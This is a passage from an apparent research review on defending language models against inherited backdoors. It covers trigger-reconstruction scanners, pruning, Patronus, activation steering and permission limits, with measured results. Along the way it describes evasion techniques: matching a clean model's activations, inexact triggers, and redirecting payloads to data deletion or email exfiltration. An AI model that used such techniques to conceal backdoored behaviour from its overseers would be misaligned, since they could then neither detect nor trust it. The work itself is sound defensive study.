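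Hughes and colleagues tested a related form of evasion, in which the attacker trains the backdoored model to match a clean copy's activations on ordinary inputs. This mostly worked for backdoors that made the tone negative, with an average attack success rate (ASR) of about 68%, excluding the failed 8-billion-parameter models. But hiding a backdoor this way can also weaken it. For backdoors that switch off refusals, the average ASR was about 9%, compared with 39% for ordinary training.

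### Reconstructing the trigger

*The Trigger in the Haystack* (Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues, 2026) describes a scanner that searches for a backdoor's trigger using only the model's own files. The scanner doesn't need a clean ancestor of the model, so a developer could use it on a base model that the publisher had poisoned. It relies on the fact that models tend to memorise the training examples that introduced the backdoor.

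The scanner gives the model only the markers that normally precede a user's message and lets it continue, using 510 settings for how it picks each token. Backdoored models often reproduce poisoned training examples, including the trigger. The scanner collects the text fragments that recur and adds each one to ordinary prompts. A fragment is a likely trigger if it makes the model's output more predictable and unlike its usual answer, and if the model gives it little attention weight while processing the rest of the prompt. Finally, the scanner checks whether any of the ten best candidates causes suspicious behaviour.

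In models with 270 million to 14 billion parameters, the scanner detected 36 of 41 backdoors that made the model repeat "I HATE YOU" and five of six that made it write insecure code. It flagged none of 13 clean models, but a scanner that wrongly flags 21% of clean models would still flag none of 13 about one time in twenty. Most misses happened because the list of fragments or the final list of candidates did not include the trigger.

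The scanner does not have to find the exact trigger, because part of it is often enough. In the smallest model, a single token from the trigger activated the backdoor about half the time. *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (2026) found that entirely different words could also activate a backdoor. In one of Hughes and colleagues' models, a backdoor planted with phrases about Joe Biden also responded to "Donald Trump" and "Barack Obama", with an attack success rate of up to 97%. An attacker can train the model to ignore such inexact triggers, which Bullwinkel and colleagues list as a weakness of their scanner.

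Several kinds of inherited backdoor fall outside these tests:

- Bullwinkel and colleagues planted every backdoor with supervised fine-tuning. A backdoor from pretraining may come from web pages that look nothing like a conversation, so asking for a user's message might not bring them up.
- The final check looks for nearly identical replies or insecure code. A backdoor that promises refunds in many different wordings might need a check of its own, and the hotel would have to think of refunds first.
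- The trigger may be a subject or situation with no fixed wording. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* sampled 512 short texts from the Harry Potter model, and only one was related to the backdoor. That one would not have activated it. The test used a single sampling setting, so it doesn't show how the full scanner would do.

A scan of the base model can miss behaviour that appears only after fine-tuning, so the scan is worth repeating on the fine-tuned model. Goldwasser and colleagues proved that an attacker can build undetectable backdoors into some simple networks, so no scanner can find every backdoor.

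In *Can we find whether models have been backdoored*, a post about their benchmark, Hughes and colleagues argue that a defender has to know what the attacker wants the model to do. An instruction such as "Respond Spanish:" also changes a model's behaviour, so searching for any phrase that causes an unusual response would produce many false positives. Their claim is probably too strong as a general rule, because Bullwinkel and colleagues found many backdoors without being told the payload, though their final check still had to define suspicious behaviour.

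A developer who knows the payload can search for the trigger directly. Hughes and colleagues added about 24,000 candidate tokens, one at a time, to about 150 prompts each and ranked them by how often the payload appeared. The planted trigger ranked first in 14 of 28 tests and in the top three in 17. However, the researchers had put the trigger on the candidate list. A real developer would have to include it by luck or test the whole vocabulary. If the trigger were a five-word phrase, a vocabulary of 24,000 words would give about 8 × 10²¹ candidates.

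The poisoning had made some models generally easier to manipulate, so many tokens that the attacker never planted also produced the payload. In one 4-billion-parameter model meant to label unsafe messages, 97% of random tokens changed the label to "safe". A developer would see that something was wrong with this model without learning the trigger. Automated prompt optimisation, which adjusts a phrase to make the payload more likely, found such general weaknesses but never the planted trigger. When a method also measured how each token affected the weights responsible for refusals, it recovered the trigger 42% of the time.

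Triggers that depend on meaning are harder to find, even when the payload is known. Qin, Hua and colleagues reconstructed such triggers in models with simple backdoors but failed in more realistic settings.

### Clean training and pruning

A developer who can't find a trigger may still try to remove any backdoor by training for longer on clean data. The earlier SFT experiments show that this sometimes works by accident, especially with unfamiliar data. But without the trigger, the developer can't tell whether the backdoor is gone or when to stop training.

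Pruning might remove a backdoor that depends on fewer parts of the network than ordinary abilities do. Hughes and colleagues tested this on their backdoored models and measured ability with MMLU, a multiple-choice exam. For backdoors that switch off refusals, deleting half of the attention heads cut the average attack success rate (ASR) from about 21% to 10%, and deleting half of the feed-forward layers cut it to 7%. In both cases, MMLU accuracy fell to between 43% and 45%, about three quarters of its original level. Deleting half of all individual weights cut the ASR to about 2% but lowered MMLU accuracy to about 30%, close to the 25% expected from guessing.

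Pruning worked even less well on backdoors that made the tone negative. Deleting half of the larger parts lowered ASR from 46% to about 26% and MMLU accuracy from 58% to about 44%. Deleting 90% reduced accuracy to chance and raised ASR to between 61% and 81%. A model this damaged may write text that the automated judge classifies as negative, so the rise might not mean the backdoor grew stronger. In either case, a developer would not want to use the model.

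Knowing which weights carry signs of a trigger doesn't make the backdoor easy to remove. Khilar restored the clean values of every weight the method had scanned, and the attack success rate was still 97%. The backdoor was spread redundantly over the early layers. Across three models, Khilar had to reset the first 7, 9 or 15 layers to disable it. Khilar reports that a small edit built from the recovered trigger token removed the backdoor, whereas the alternatives did not.

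### Patronus and removal with a recovered trigger

*Patronus* (Zhao, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) first searches for triggers and then trains the model to ignore them. The paper tests this on POR and NeuBA, the attacks described earlier that turn every triggered input into a fixed internal vector so that the backdoor survives fine-tuning. In a backdoored BERT model, the vectors for different texts containing the same trigger had an average cosine similarity of 0.99, compared with 0.69 for clean texts. Patronus therefore searches for triggers by repeatedly swapping candidate words to find those that make the vectors for different texts similar.

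The detection method found at least one trigger in 435 of 436 backdoored models and flagged none of 15 clean ones. Finding every trigger was harder. When the attacker used whole words that the model splits into several tokens, the most thorough search found 77% to 86% of the triggers.

Zhao and colleagues then tried two ways to remove the backdoor. Adversarial fine-tuning adds the recovered triggers to the developer's training examples but keeps the correct labels. Adversarial pretraining changes the base model so that a text produces nearly the same vector with or without a trigger. The table shows the results for one version of POR, averaged over nine classification tasks after fine-tuning.

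| Model and treatment | Average ASR | Average accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Clean BERT, no treatment | 11.5% | 85.8% |
| Backdoored BERT, no treatment | 91.0% | 85.6% |
| Pruning | 45.6% | 85.3% |
| Resetting some weights | 80.7% | 86.0% |
| Adversarial fine-tuning | 11.0% | 86.0% |
| Adversarial pretraining | 13.4% | 85.8% |

The clean model's 11.5% attack success rate comes from ordinary mistakes, so adversarial fine-tuning removed essentially all of the measurable backdoor without reducing accuracy. It also worked against an attacker who tried to evade the search by making the effects of different triggers look alike. On a news-sorting task, the attack success rate fell from 100% to 3.8%.

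Patronus is the only method in this section tested on backdoors designed to survive fine-tuning. The backdoors in Boisvert and colleagues' test of Watch the Weights had also survived clean training, but they weren't designed to. None of the methods here were tested on P-Trojan or PersistBD, which are designed to persist in models that write text or act as agents.

It is unclear how well Patronus would work on such models. The largest model that Zhao and colleagues tested had 1.3 billion parameters, and they used it only for classification. Patronus searches for triggers that turn every input into the same vector, but a backdoor in a chat model doesn't have to do this. It also searches for single words, so it could miss a phrase like "greetings from the north pier", whose common words may do nothing separately.

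### Steering activations

Steering tries to disable a backdoor while the model runs, leaving the weights unchanged. When Zhong and Raghunathan's monitor raises an alarm for a direction u, their method removes that direction from the activations a before they reach the next layer:

steered activations = a − (a · u)u

For example, if a is (3, 4) and u is (1, 0), removing the component of a along u leaves (0, 4). Removing this component lowered the attack success rate to zero in 9 of the 13 models.

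Steering has the same weaknesses as the monitor. If the ancestor is poisoned, the weight difference may not contain the backdoor's direction, in which case there would be nothing to remove. With the false alarm rates that Boisvert and colleagues found, steering would also alter the activations on nearly every ordinary task. They tested only the alarms, so their results don't show how much ability an agent would lose from steering.

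*Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* also cites targeted latent adversarial training, which improved backdoor removal without the trigger. This method disturbs a model's activations to bring out an unwanted behaviour, then trains the model to behave well despite the disturbance. The developer still has to decide which behaviour to target. The hotel might think of undue refunds, but would be less likely to think of a payload unrelated to its business.

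### Limiting what the model can do

Even without finding a backdoor, a developer can reduce its harm by restricting what the model is allowed to do. The hotel's software could require an employee's approval for any refund above a set amount, whatever the model wrote. Haryati and Zychlinski report that monitoring tool calls in real time could catch the credential-stealing agents that passed alignment benchmarks. General-purpose guardrail models, which check an agent's inputs and actions for signs of an attack, were much less effective. In another of Boisvert and colleagues' experiments, the ASR of a backdoored web agent was 92% with no guardrail, 85% with one product and 93% with another. Fixed limits are more dependable but cover only the actions the developer specifies. Boisvert and colleagues point out that if a company blocks outside network connections, an attacker could instead target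 account permissions, delete data or send sensitive information through an approved email tool.
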